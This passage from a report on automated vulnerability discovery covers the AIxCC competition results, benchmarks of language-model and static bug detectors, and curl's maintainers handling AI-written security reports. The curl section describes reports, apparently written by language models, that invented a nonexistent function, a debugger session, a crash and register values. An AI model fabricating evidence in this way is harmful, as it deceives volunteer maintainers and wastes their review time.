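| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 38% | 68% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 20% | 77% |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 10% | 0% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 9% | 25% |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | $600 | $7,100 | 0% | 67% |

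The top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). The accuracy multiplier was lenient, but it decided second place. Theori lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so its wrong submissions cost it $1.5 million. Most of them came in bursts on a few tasks, probably in part because Theori's system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

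Breakdowns affected the ranking even more. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining points partway through, probably because a Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. After Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, the system produced only duplicates, more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

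DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which it compared with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of each successful proof, patch, judgement or bundle and $359,000 as total spending, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 distinct submissions from the seven teams, right or wrong. The $152 figure therefore probably includes duplicates, and each distinct success cost more than $600 on average. Atlantis spent about $103,000 and submitted 43 distinct proofs, all correct, or roughly $2,400 per proof, including the cost of its patches.

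### How much the models contributed

All seven systems ran fuzzers and all seven used language models to write patches. They differed in how they looked for flaws.

Atlantis combined several fuzzers with model-driven search methods, which all shared their inputs. Buttercup followed fixed procedures and called a model only where ordinary tools fell short, yet its team, Trail of Bits, was the only one to spend more on models than on computing. RoboDuck gave models the most freedom. Models and a static analyser listed suspicious places in the code, and other models tried to write inputs that triggered bugs there. BugBuster relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models in minor roles such as writing starting inputs.

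In all these designs, a model could wrongly suspect a flaw without causing a false report, because the system could run the program on the proposed input and discard the input if nothing crashed. But this check could reject valid findings if it differed from the organisers' test. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so systems that ran the input only once discarded a valid proof.

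Zhang and colleagues tested what fuzzing could find by itself by running ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach planted flaws, giving each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect highly structured input, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down.

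The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks limited to a particular code change. Some lay behind compression, URL encoding or text patterns, which stop a fuzzer much as exact checks stopped AFL in Driller's experiments. Zhang and colleagues credit most of the 22 to language models, partly because three teams that added little else to basic fuzzing still found several each. The evidence is indirect because nobody reran the systems without the models.

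BugBuster's result suggests that fuzzing was still enough for much of the work. It earned 70.1 points for proofs, second to Atlantis's 79.6, and spent only $1,100 on models. It lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Across the seven teams, the ranking by spending on models almost exactly matched the final ranking, but this is weak evidence that models caused the higher scores, because a system that breaks down early stops both spending and scoring.

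Team Atlanta was the only finalist to combine symbolic execution with fuzzing, and symbolic execution contributed just 1.7% of the results from its system, Atlantis, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The models did worse at judging static analysers' warnings. The organisers sent out 13, of which eight were correct. BugBuster judged ten correctly and Artiphishell nine, while a system that called every warning correct would have been right about eight. Other teams accepted a warning only if it matched a crash they had found. Like KLEE's attempts to check warnings, this could confirm a warning but never rule one out. Atlantis also matched crashes to two false warnings.

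### What planted flaws and crashes leave out

The contest measured both wrong reports and missed flaws on code that people use, with mostly automated checking. Few evaluations of bug finders do all of this. However, the 86% is the share of planted flaws that at least one of seven systems found, and the organisers chose how hard those flaws would be.

They made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the network tool shadowsocks easy to find so that those tasks would test patching and the grouping of duplicates. A few planted backdoors contained the word "flag". In the tasks limited to a change, systems had far less to read when flaws had been planted. Those tasks involved between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, while the ones without planted flaws involved from 3,200 to more than a million.

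Planted flaws also make the code differ from its public version. DARPA banned teams from comparing the two, but a model that had seen the public version in training might still have noticed an altered line, a clue that real flaws don't provide. The 25 real vulnerabilities avoid this problem, but they can't be used to measure recall because nobody knows how many others the systems missed.

Every scored task came with harnesses, and the organisers did not score the five tasks that had none. The competing systems therefore did not have to write harnesses, the step that caused so many false crashes in Google's experiments with language models. Their rejection rates are probably lower than they would have been if the systems had written their own.

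A flaw that never caused a crash could not score. Java sanitizers do stop a program for some errors that are not memory errors, such as letting an outsider run commands, and the planted flaws included several of these. But the missing parentheses in the X Window System caused no crash, so a system that reported a similar bug in the competition would have earned no points.

Proofs were also easier to check than patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with crashing inputs, to the coding agent Claude Code and to a simpler patching agent from Atlantis. Two experts then read every patch that passed the automatic tests, and judged 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of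 the picture. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the final.

### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their systems, but more than half a year later Chin and colleagues, who belong to the winning team, found that other people largely could not use them. Each system depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organisers had shut down, and one of them, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams, however, had released versions that ran locally.

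Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on a single machine against any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz. Moving three of Atlantis's bug finders to it took between one and a little over four days of work each. In runs of up to 24 hours on eight projects, with $50 of model use per run, the three found ten previously unknown bugs. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet responded to six. The projects still needed a harness. In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation took over hosting OSS-CRS (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*), and it now also hosts FuzzingBrain.

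DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, and earned $830,000 of it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt their systems to find real flaws instead of planted ones and to write reports that were easy to read. Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori, which now sells its system under the name Xint, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

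## Language models and static analysers on known vulnerabilities

Many language-model bug finders return only written warnings, with no crash to check. Researchers therefore test them on vulnerabilities that have already been found and fixed, but for several years most of these tests gave misleading results.

### Tests on single functions

Until about 2025, researchers usually tested a model by giving it one function and asking whether the function was vulnerable. They took the functions from code changes that had fixed a security flaw, and labelled the version before the fix as vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, review the problems others found in these datasets.

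In 2023, Croft and colleagues found that 20% to 71% of labels were inaccurate. One likely reason is that a change can mix the security fix with unrelated edits, as Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The History Is the Detector*. A function that never had a flaw can then be labelled "vulnerable".

Other labels were correct, but nobody could have determined them from the function alone. Risse and colleagues inspected functions by hand and found many that were vulnerable only because of how other code called them. The LibRaw function that relies on its caller to pass valid input would pose the same problem, since a model given only that function has no information about what its callers pass.

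The usual score was also easy to inflate. Most papers reported accuracy or F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a model that has learned nothing from the code and labels every function vulnerable has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

The PrimeVul dataset introduced a harder test, in which a model gets credit only if it flags a vulnerable function and clears its repaired version. In 2024, GPT-4 did this for about 13% of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the same kind of test with newer models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, asking about each function three times and taking the majority answer.

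| Model | Correct | Flagged both | Cleared both | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B (a small open model) | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models tested through commercial services, mainly because it flagged almost everything as vulnerable. Each model gave the same verdict on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code in 68% to 87% of pairs.

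Some of the correct answers are also due to luck. A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p gets an expected p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones corrects for this guessing. Qwen3-8B then falls from 21% to 10%, below Claude Opus 4.8 at 16%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models, and for 37 of all 68 models the difference between correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

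These scores are weak evidence that the models cannot find bugs. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs, and some pairs are impossible to decide without more code. On PrimeVul's own pairs, the 2026 models scored between 7% and 18%, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. Results on whole projects are very different, so the single-function test probably misses much of the improvement.

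### Benchmarks that use whole projects

Newer benchmarks usually supply more of the program and check the explanation as well as the verdict. *Antaeus* (2026), which tests Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on flaws in a program's logic, counts a detection only if the reported location and conditions explain the known vulnerability. *RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 pieces of safe code meant to trigger false positives. *ChainVul* (2026) records the statements and conditions that lead to the flaw in each of its 1,000 samples, so that researchers can compare a model's reasoning with them.

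In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities in eight open source projects. Their own company, AISLE, had discovered all 95 with its language-model analyser. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the findings without being told which model had produced them, and accepted only those with the right code path, cause, attack condition and effect. The best of the ten, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 in four passes. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but only 31% of those in C.

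The test was easier than a real search because the researchers told each model which files to examine and a language-model analyser had already found every vulnerability in the set. It also measured only recall. The models made roughly three to four distinct reports for each known vulnerability they found, and nobody checked how many of the other reports were correct.

### Eleven tools on 265 vulnerabilities

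Li and colleagues measured missed flaws on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight kinds, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. They measured false warnings on recent versions of the 24 open source projects, including parts of Linux, and found that about 92% of the sampled warnings were wrong.

Four of the eleven tools were ordinary static analysers. Two, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, were general coding agents, which can search files and run commands. The other five were specialised detectors, in which a fixed program calls a model for particular steps. IRIS, for instance, uses a model to list the functions that bring in outside data and those that could handle it unsafely. The static analyser CodeQL then looks for paths between them.

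Li and colleagues' *sampled false discovery rate* (SFDR) is the share of false warnings in a sample of up to 300 warnings per tool and project. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia project, and 76% of those sampled were false. If all of gpac's warnings were counted at that rate, instead of at most 300, CodeQL's overall figure for C and C++ would fall from 86% to about 77%.

The table gives the results for the specialised detectors with GPT-5.4. Some tools cover only one language or only some kinds of flaw.

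| Tool | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java | SFDR, C/C++ | SFDR, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | – | 95% | – |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% | – |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | – | 79% |
| INFERROI | – | 33 of 50 | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA | – | 1 of 39 | – | 100% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% | 77% |
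| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – | 86% | – |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 100% | 93% |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 | – | 86% |

The two agents found most of the known flaws, and CodeQL found 14%. RepoAudit found almost nothing in C and C++, although it used the same model as Codex, so its fixed procedure was probably the cause.

Tools often missed flaws because they lacked information about what a project's own functions do. To find a memory leak, for example, a tool has to identify which functions allocate memory and which release it. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for allocating functions and missed one called `nlmsg_new`. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of these functions, Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks instead of 34, Claude Code found 48 instead of 40, and CodeQL found 28 instead of 3.

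On the 24 current projects, Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 35 were judged real, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 28 were judged real. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, which suggests that Codex checked more before reporting. Codex's false-positive rates in the table are 9%, which is below the 20% that Coverity aimed for, and 32%, which is close to the 30% at which Coverity's users began to lose trust. Every other rate in the table is far higher.

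The two Codex rates are imprecise because each comes from only 22 warnings, and one more false warning would raise either by about 4.5 percentage points. Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 labels by hand, up to five true and five false for each tool on each project, and agreed with 94% of them. This check should have covered most of Codex's own warnings. Codex also reported fewer than two warnings per project, which makes it easier to be right, and nobody knows what it missed in those projects.

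### Why the warnings were wrong, and what they cost

Li and colleagues had Codex assign one main cause to each false warning. In 63% of them, the tool had misjudged what the code does. IRIS, for example, treated Java's `Map.put()`, which just stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced 44% of these errors, so the total mostly reflects the noisiest tools.

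Another 15% arose because the tool did not follow the code far enough. Claude Code reported a leak in Linux because a function could return without releasing memory it had allocated, but its caller releases that memory if the function fails. In about 9%, the tool overlooked something in the code it did follow, such as a check that made the code safe. Another mistake involved the text editor Vim, which has two functions with the same name for two operating systems. Each build includes only one of them, but a model assumed that the program called one and then the other.

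Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project, or about $3.70 for each warning judged real. Claude Code averaged $9.67 per project, or about $8.30 for each such warning. Some specialised detectors cost far more. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged $173 per project and cost $1,248 on one of them.

For the agents, the larger cost is the time a person spends checking warnings. At the researchers' pace of about 25 minutes per warning, checking all of Claude Code's warnings would take about two hours per real flaw, and checking Codex's about half an hour.

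### Models as filters for static warnings

A company that already runs a static analyser can also use a language model to discard the false warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this on 433 warnings from the in-house analyser of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The warnings concerned null pointers, accesses outside an array and division by zero, and Tencent's reviewers had found 105 of them real and 328 false.

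Simply asking a model about each warning worked badly. GPT-4o removed 45% of the false warnings but also dismissed 34% of the real bugs. The best method was LLM4PFA, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the path to the suspected bug, and a model to assess whether the program can follow that path. KLEE uses a constraint solver for much the same purpose.

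Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave the job to agents that can open other files in the project. They used 50 CodeQL warnings from Java projects and 50 from C and C++ projects.

| Warnings | Method and model | False warnings removed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| Java projects | OpenHands agent, GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
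| Java projects | OpenHands agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Java projects | OpenHands agent, DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

With Claude Opus 4, the Tencent filter would reduce the warnings to read from 433 to about 112, but it would also dismiss about 13 real bugs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many warnings people would otherwise have read. At Tencent they read all of them, spending 10 minutes on each and another 10 on any that the first reader considered false. Because the model dismissed more bugs than the company would accept, Du and colleagues suggest letting it replace one of the two rounds. The model cost at most 12 cents per warning.

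A single accuracy figure can hide how many real warnings a model dismisses. LineVul, an older learned classifier, reached 76% accuracy on the Tencent warnings by calling every one of them false. GPT-5 had a milder form of the same problem on the Java projects, where it removed nearly all the false warnings but also two-thirds of the real ones. Nobody would notice these losses in daily use, because nobody reads dismissed warnings. A team could avoid losing real warnings by moving doubtful ones to the bottom of the list instead of deleting them.

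The last row of the table is the most encouraging. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same warnings from a single prompt, it identified only 8 of the 22 false ones. Xiong and Zhang credit most of the agent's gain to moving between files and working in several steps. But the set has only 50 warnings, and some of those labelled real may concern problems such as unused code, which few people would call a bug. The two people who labelled the warnings also disagreed at first about 7 of them.

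### Flaws the model may have seen in training

If a model read about a vulnerability during training, a test on that vulnerability partly measures memory. Researchers call this *contamination*, and many of these benchmarks are at risk of it because they use public records. *JavaVulBench* (2026) compared the publication date of each vulnerability in its test set with the date each model's training data ended. For the most capable models, up to 59% of the vulnerabilities were old enough that they could have been in the training data.

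Having seen a vulnerability in training seems to have little effect on a model's score, at least when the test asks for a verdict on a piece of code. In *JavaVulBench*, the four strongest commercial models scored better on the newer vulnerabilities than on the whole set. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested five leading models on vulnerabilities from after their training and found no significant difference in how often their reasoning was wrong. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found that open models had no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities they had already seen. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra training improved by 33 percentage points on the seen vulnerabilities and by 36 on the unseen ones.

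All these comparisons are limited because old and new vulnerabilities may also differ in difficulty. *JavaVulBench* suggests that its older ones were harder, and such a difference could hide a benefit from memory.

Less is known about how memory affects agents searching whole projects. The 265 vulnerabilities in Li and colleagues' test were public, so memory may have raised the recall of Codex and Claude Code. Li and colleagues read the agents' records and found no sign that either had relied on a remembered description or fix. Memory is less likely to have affected the agents' false discovery rates, because 21 of the 24 projects were in versions newer than both models' training data, though much of the code in them was older. Memory is also unlikely to explain Xiong and Zhang's result on C and C++ warnings, because the flaws in those projects were fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet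 4's training data ended.

An agent with internet access could also look up the answer during the test. Li and colleagues switched off web search for this reason, and so did Xiong and Zhang. When Xiong and Zhang repeated 50 cases with browsing allowed, the agent identified 41 false warnings, compared with 43 without it, so browsing did not help in that test.

### Answers that change from run to run

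Coverity tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per release, but a language model can give different results on the same code from one run to the next. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several models, including versions of Claude, Codex and Gemini, three times on the same task. None produced consistent results across all three runs, though Gemini came close.

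*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) measured how much the confirmed flaws found in two identical runs overlap. The "harness" is the software around the model. The number of flaws found in both runs, divided by the number found in either, was between 0.35 and 0.83 depending on the model. If both runs found equally many flaws and the overlap is J, each run found (1 + J) / 2 of the combined total, or between about 68% and 91%.

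In Simecek and colleagues' tests of ten small models, one pass found on average 68% of the vulnerabilities that four passes found. Using different models helped slightly more than rerunning the same one. The expected number found was 68 of the 95 vulnerabilities with one pass from each of the four best models, and 65 with four passes of the best model. Extra passes also produce more reports that someone has to read.

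Li and colleagues ran each tool once, so the difference between the 66 flaws Codex found in C and C++ and the 65 Claude Code found is too small to show that either is better. Larger gaps, such as the one between the agents and CodeQL, are reliable.

Running a model repeatedly might also help to separate true reports from false ones, if the true ones recur more often. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript programs, running each configuration five times. They work for Snyk, which sells a static analyser, and they used that analyser's findings as the reference. Of the 158 model findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared in only one.

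This suggests keeping only the findings that recur, but that rule would have worked badly in Simecek and colleagues' test. In 62% of the cases where one of their models found a known vulnerability, it did so in only some of the four passes. The difference probably comes from the tests. Snyk used small programs with many familiar flaws, and counted a finding as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place. Simecek and colleagues used cheaper models on flaws in large, mature projects, and required each finding to identify the right cause.

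Some false reports also appear in every run. One of the Snyk programs built a database query from a user's input without any protection and passed it to a function called `dbQuery`. The Claude models reported an injection flaw in all 25 runs, but `dbQuery` only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there was no database to attack. They also reported an injection flaw in all 25 runs of another program. Snyk's analyser had not reported that one, but Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. A majority vote would have kept both reports, and telling them apart meant reading what the called function does.

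## curl: AI-written vulnerability reports as the maintainers saw them

In open source projects, volunteers often have to read the bug reports that language models produce. The fullest account of this work comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and many online services. He has worked on curl full time since 2019 and writes about its security reports almost every week. He is writing about reports he handles himself, often with some frustration, but he publishes his counts. Since about the start of 2025, curl has also generally made rejected reports public along with confirmed ones, so outsiders can check many of his verdicts.

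### Crashes that never happened

In April 2019 curl started a *bug bounty*, paying people who reported vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations. Six years later, Stenberg posted a tally on Mastodon. Of 520 reports, 78 described confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. He had marked 11 as "AI slop", and the other 327 were invalid for other reasons. So 85% of the reports did not describe a vulnerability. Language models can explain only part of that, because they were not widely available for much of the period.

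The slop was still a new kind of false report. Stenberg's list of examples opens with a report, marked critical, which claimed that code changes for a known curl vulnerability had leaked onto the internet. He analyses another in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). It attributed a vulnerability to a particular function and cited as evidence a debugger session, a crash and the contents of the processor's registers. curl has no such function, and the debugger session, crash and register values were all invented.

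Coverity's false warnings pointed to real code, and the crashes caused by faulty harnesses did occur, but a language model can write a crash log without running anything. Maintainers were used to treating crash logs as strong evidence, so an invented one probably took longer to dismiss than a bare claim.

The obvious defence is to require a reproducer, but maintainers still have to check it. In his weekly email of 19 September 2025, Stenberg mentioned two reports whose "reproducible code" did not use curl. That same week, curl also received several very accurate and detailed reports, most of them from one researcher, Joshua Rogers.

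curl was then getting three or four reports a week, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. The security team had seven members. Assessing a report took anything from hours to several days, and usually involved several of them.

According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He attributed the fall partly to slop. Reports that were not obvious slop had also got worse, presumably because AI had misled their senders too, and some people argued at great length that a minor finding was critical but never helped to fix anything.

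Yet the same tools were finding real flaws. According to an email from one week in December 2025, two of that week's six reports were clearly slop and one was real, and AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was then waiting to publish.

### Ending payment

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, having paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped that people would stop sending made-up claims if there was nothing to gain. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting system, and continued to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent slop.

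People had often suggested charging a small fee for each report instead. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refunds would add work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

Reports became less frequent at first, though he noted in his email of 12 February that some slop had already reached the new inbox. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payment. GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop, and it emailed the full text of private reports to the team. Reports then became more frequent than before, arriving every 20 hours on average by mid-April.

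Ending payment therefore did not reduce the volume for long. It is harder to tell whether it got rid of the slop, because the models were improving at the same time. Payment also cannot fully explain why curl had received so much. HackerOne compared curl with other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

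Issues in the bug tracker of QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, began to rise sharply at about the same time. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, dates the change to around March and links it to a jump in the models' ability to diagnose security problems. Better models would explain why both projects got more reports at once, and why the quality of curl's reports improved.

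### Real bugs with the wrong label

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop had stopped being a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%.

*ignore the slop* (2026), published in October, explains why he does not call the new reports "slop". The word suggests that the content is wrong or misleading, but these reports are typically accurate, though far too long. Hundreds had arrived in the preceding few months, and all of them involved AI to some extent.

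| Period | Reports | Invented | Bugs, not vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Hours between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to spring 2025 | 520 | 2% | 20% | 15% | about 100 |
| 2025 | 3 or 4 a week in September | 2 of 6 in one December week | – | below 5% | about 50 in September |
| 2026 | about 8 a week in April, 10 a day at a peak in October | practically none since spring | about 43% | 15–16% in April | 20 in April, 2 to 3 at the October peak |

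The 43% is the average for reports earlier in the year, from Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*. There were about 1.3 mislabelled bugs for every confirmed vulnerability in the first six years of the bounty, and nearly three in 2026.

If the 43% and the 15–16% both hold for most of 2026, about two-fifths of the reports described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with reports being "typically accurate", unless many were duplicates or accurate descriptions of intended behaviour. Stenberg's email of 11 April mentions several recent reports in which the underlying problem was unclear documentation.

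Many of the mislabelled bugs came from unlikely combinations of options in libcurl, curl's library, which has hundreds of options that applications can combine in an almost unlimited number of ways. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that a model finds a sequence that does something unexpected, but that no real application is likely to use. Other sequences go wrong every time, so any developer who tried one would notice at once. Both kinds of bug are real, but they put almost nobody at risk.

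A reproducer cannot settle whether a bug is a vulnerability, as Debian's developers had found with Mayhem's crashes in 2013. Stenberg says models now often produce good reproducers, which used to be a hard part of the reporter's job. But in November a company sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scan, with reproducers, and the team judged 36 to be ordinary bugs.

The same problem is clearer in QEMU, where a memory error could be a vulnerability in one part of the code and an ordinary bug in another. The project treats attacks by an untrusted guest system as a security matter when QEMU is running virtual machines, but not when it is translating another processor's instructions in software, because nobody designed that part to be secure.

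Stenberg points out that human reporters are also bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The label still matters, because the project puts a possible vulnerability ahead of all other work. In September, AISLE, the company behind *HoF-Bench*, sent curl 160 problems that it had labelled as ordinary bugs. According to that week's email, the team agreed that most were genuine and fixed them in whatever order it liked, with no deadline.

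### Correct reports, sent several times

A report can also correctly describe a real vulnerability that the maintainers already know about, because several people now run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaws. Stenberg has noticed that when curl publishes a batch of vulnerabilities with their fixes, many researchers immediately have their models look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

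OSS-Fuzz can remove most duplicates automatically because each crash comes with a stack trace. Two written reports of the same flaw may use entirely different wording and point to different lines, so someone has to understand both before closing one as a duplicate. Before October, curl also kept reports private until it had dealt with them, so the second person to find a flaw usually had no way of knowing that it had already been reported.

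In a little over a year, the typical wasted report went from describing a bug that did not exist to exaggerating the seriousness of a real one, and duplicates also became common. Both are harder to dismiss than invented bugs. A maintainer can search the code to confirm that a function does not exist, but rejecting an exaggerated claim about a real bug requires working out what could go wrong and for whom. Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess.

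### The cost to maintainers

Better reports also meant more real vulnerabilities. At four reports a week and a 5% success rate, curl would confirm one vulnerability every five weeks. At one report every 20 hours and a 15% success rate, it would confirm more than one a week. For each one, the team has to write a fix, trace when the flaw first appeared, and write an advisory.

In *The pressure*, a post from May 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024. He was spending almost all his working days on them. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his colleagues.

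The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a break it called the "summer of bliss", though paying customers still got support. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days, and they had time again to review features and improve documentation. Stenberg expected a surge of reports in August, but late that month they were arriving only slowly.

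Reports surged in September. Stenberg cleared the inbox early in the month and confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities, and half a dozen new reports arrived straight afterwards. By 18 September twenty vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, on top of 45 already published in 2026. In May the project had guessed that the year's total might reach 55. It published 24 with the release of 14 October, according to that week's email, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81 during the year, by Stenberg's count in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years.

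Nearly all were of low or medium severity, but curl rated one of the vulnerabilities fixed in October as high, only its third such rating since 2021.

curl received about ten reports a day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's email of the 24th. If each took four hours to assess, which is within his range of hours to days, ten a day would occupy five people full time. Producing reports costs much less than assessing them. In an example his slides quote from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

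QEMU's maintainers also complain about the volume. Previously inactive accounts would suddenly fill the bug tracker, and one person raised 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Bennée, who calls such reports slop, says they have become harder to recognise as they become more plausible.

He describes a report of nearly 4,000 words that came with a custom test program. It took him a while to understand the reported problem, and he still could not tell whether it was critical. He thought a specialist would have to decide. QEMU had repeatedly changed its reporting form to get more detail from people, but reports written with language models now contain far more detail than anyone wanted.

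A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers suggests that the strain extends beyond curl. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Maintainers of the large projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller ones worried most about code quality.

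The survey is weak evidence about how many bug reports are wrong, because it covered code changes rather than vulnerability reports and its category includes good code written by a model. It does fit what curl's maintainers saw in October, when the number of code changes made with AI rose steeply and some contributors seemed not to understand their own submissions. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open changes at a time.

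### What a stricter filter would turn away

In October Stenberg considered refusing all low-severity vulnerabilities but decided it would not work. curl can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own software, but the CVE system allows appeals, so if curl refused a number for a real vulnerability, someone else would assign one.

Since 26 October, curl has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker and only more serious ones privately. Over the previous few years, the team had been able to quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity. A public report gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before the fix ships. Stenberg accepted this risk because the flaws are minor and researchers almost never understate a problem. He did not expect the total work to shrink, but hoped more people would share it.

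*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl team assesses reports. A maintainer labels each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then rates it as low, medium or not a vulnerability, and will reconsider if someone objects convincingly.

The team has also been raising the bar for "low", so some flaws that would once have got a CVE number now count as ordinary bugs. This seems relatively safe, since the team still means to fix those bugs and outsiders can challenge the rating. But it makes figures from before and after the change hard to compare, because the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities would fall even if the reports stayed as good.

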